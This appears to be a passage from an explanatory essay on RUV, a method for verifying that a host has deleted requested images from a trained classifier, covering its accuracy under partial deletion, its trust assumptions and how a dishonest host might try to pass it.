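RUV's trials contained no marks, but one experiment comes close to mark-only deletion. The host retrained a CIFAR10 model without a certain share of the requested pictures, and the verifier tested for the whole request:

| Share of the request carried out | Accepted, class requests | Accepted, sample requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| A quarter | 6.8% | 3.7% |
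| Three quarters | 84.2% | 64.7% |
| All | 99.6% | 96.1% |

A host that deletes a quarter of the data will almost certainly fail, but one that deletes three quarters will usually pass. At these rates, a host that still used 25 of the owner's 100 photos would have about a two-in-three chance of passing. The model's accuracy on the retained data changed by less than one percentage point throughout, so it would not reveal the incomplete deletion either.

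RUV therefore measures how much has changed but returns only a yes or no. An owner who wants to know whether the host has deleted everything would need a stricter cut-off, which would also fail honest hosts more often. *TruVRF*'s estimate of the number of deleted pictures is more informative here, but it has a typical error of 5% to 8% and could easily miss a handful of pictures.

Half of the owner's 100 photos carry the yellow square. If the host removed all influence from those 50 photos but none from the other 50, it would have completed half the deletion request. Half falls between the shares at which RUV nearly always rejects and those at which it usually accepts, so RUV could either accept or reject the deletion.

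If the host removed only the link between the square and "teapot", it would have deleted even less, yet the mark could make an internal test less reliable. The internal representations of photos with a square could shift a lot while those of other people's photos stayed the same, and that pattern counts as evidence of deletion in RUV.

The owner could avoid this by having the verifier test only the 50 ordinary photos. Deleting only the marks leaves these photos' influence in the model, so they should have changed no more than the matched retained samples, and RUV should reject. Nobody has tried this, and it would leave the verifier with fewer photos.

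Numbers matter a great deal here. Most of the sample requests in the CIFAR10 trials covered 5,000 pictures, a tenth of the dataset. With 500 pictures, accuracy fell to 80.6%. Most of these errors are probably honest deletions that failed, since the cut-off limits the opposite error to about 5%. Zhou and colleagues also derive a bound on the chance of failing an honest host, whose main term shrinks in proportion to

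1 / (n · δ²),

where n is the number of requested photos and δ is how much more they change than the retained ones. If the effect is half as large, the verifier needs four times as many photos for the same bound. Like IndirectVerify, RUV therefore suits a hospital better than a customer with 100 photos.

### A change is not a removal

RUV checks whether the model's representations of the photos requested for deletion have changed more than those of other photos, not whether they now match those of a model that never trained on the deleted photos. Its accuracy is also calculated on the assumption that the verifier should accept every approximate deletion, however much of the data's influence remains.

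SSD, one of the approximate methods, weakens the weights that matter most for the deleted data. After SSD removed a whole CIFAR10 category, the model still labelled 12.8% of the deleted pictures correctly, compared with 1.5% after full retraining. RUV accepted 98.4% of these deletions, almost as many as for full retraining (99.6%). An owner who wants all influence gone would consider some of these acceptances wrong.

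*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) therefore examines how a model can still differ from one retrained without the data when its answers already look right. Cosma and Finke offer two kinds of measure, one that needs a retrained model for comparison and one that does not. The first is stricter and comes closest to the definition of exact unlearning, but if a retrained model already exists, the host could use it instead.

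### What the verifier has to take on trust

RUV needs both the old model and the new one. If the host supplies the old model only after the request, the verifier can't be sure it is the one customers were using. The contracts in *TruVRF* deal with this by requiring a copy in advance, but an ordinary customer has no such contract.

RUV also assumes that the software running the model reports its internal representations faithfully. If that software belongs to the host, the verifier must still trust the host, because the host produces the evidence. She could run the models on her own machine, but a company is unlikely to give its weights to an ordinary user who uploaded photos. A regulator or an independent auditor would have a better chance of getting them.

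The same goes for the data. In sample requests, both the matched samples and the reference photos come from the retained data, which belong to other people, so an owner who asked for them would raise another privacy problem. Accuracy on these requests was 95.7% with 10,000 reference photos and 87.5% with 1,000.

Nothing in RUV shows that the model under audit is the one that answers customers, which would take a hardware or cryptographic proof.

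All the trials used image classifiers. RUV worked on seven network designs, with accuracy of 96.3% to 99.4% for class requests and 91.1% to 96.0% for sample requests. The images were small, at 32 by 32 pixels for CIFAR and 112 by 112 for the face photos. Zhou and colleagues leave generative models for later work. A language model has no fixed set of labels, so the verifier would need another way to choose comparable texts and to judge whether a deleted text still fits with them.

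### A host that prepares for the test

Zhou and colleagues analysed a host that tries to pass RUV without deleting the data, but did not include one in their trials. Their argument relies partly on the host not knowing exactly what it has to match, because the verifier chooses the retained samples, the reference photos and the shuffles after the host has submitted its model.

The rest of the argument is about cost. To forge convincing internal changes, the host would need to know what a properly unlearned model looks like inside. The direct way to find out is to carry out the deletion, so the total cost would be

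C = C(deletion) + C(imitation) + C(keeping the data's influence) ≥ C(deletion).

A host that cheats only to save computing would then gain nothing, but one that wants to keep valuable data might still do the computing needed to cheat, as with entangled marks. The inequality covers only this one strategy, and others that don't start with a real deletion may take less computing. The paper's more general result is only that passing both RUV and a test of answers takes at least as much computing as passing the test of answers alone, without establishing how much more.

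Earlier verifiers also looked safer before Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, designed dishonest hosts to defeat them. A comparable test of RUV would need a host that knows all four measures and the two-measure rule, and a verifier that keeps its choice of photos secret.
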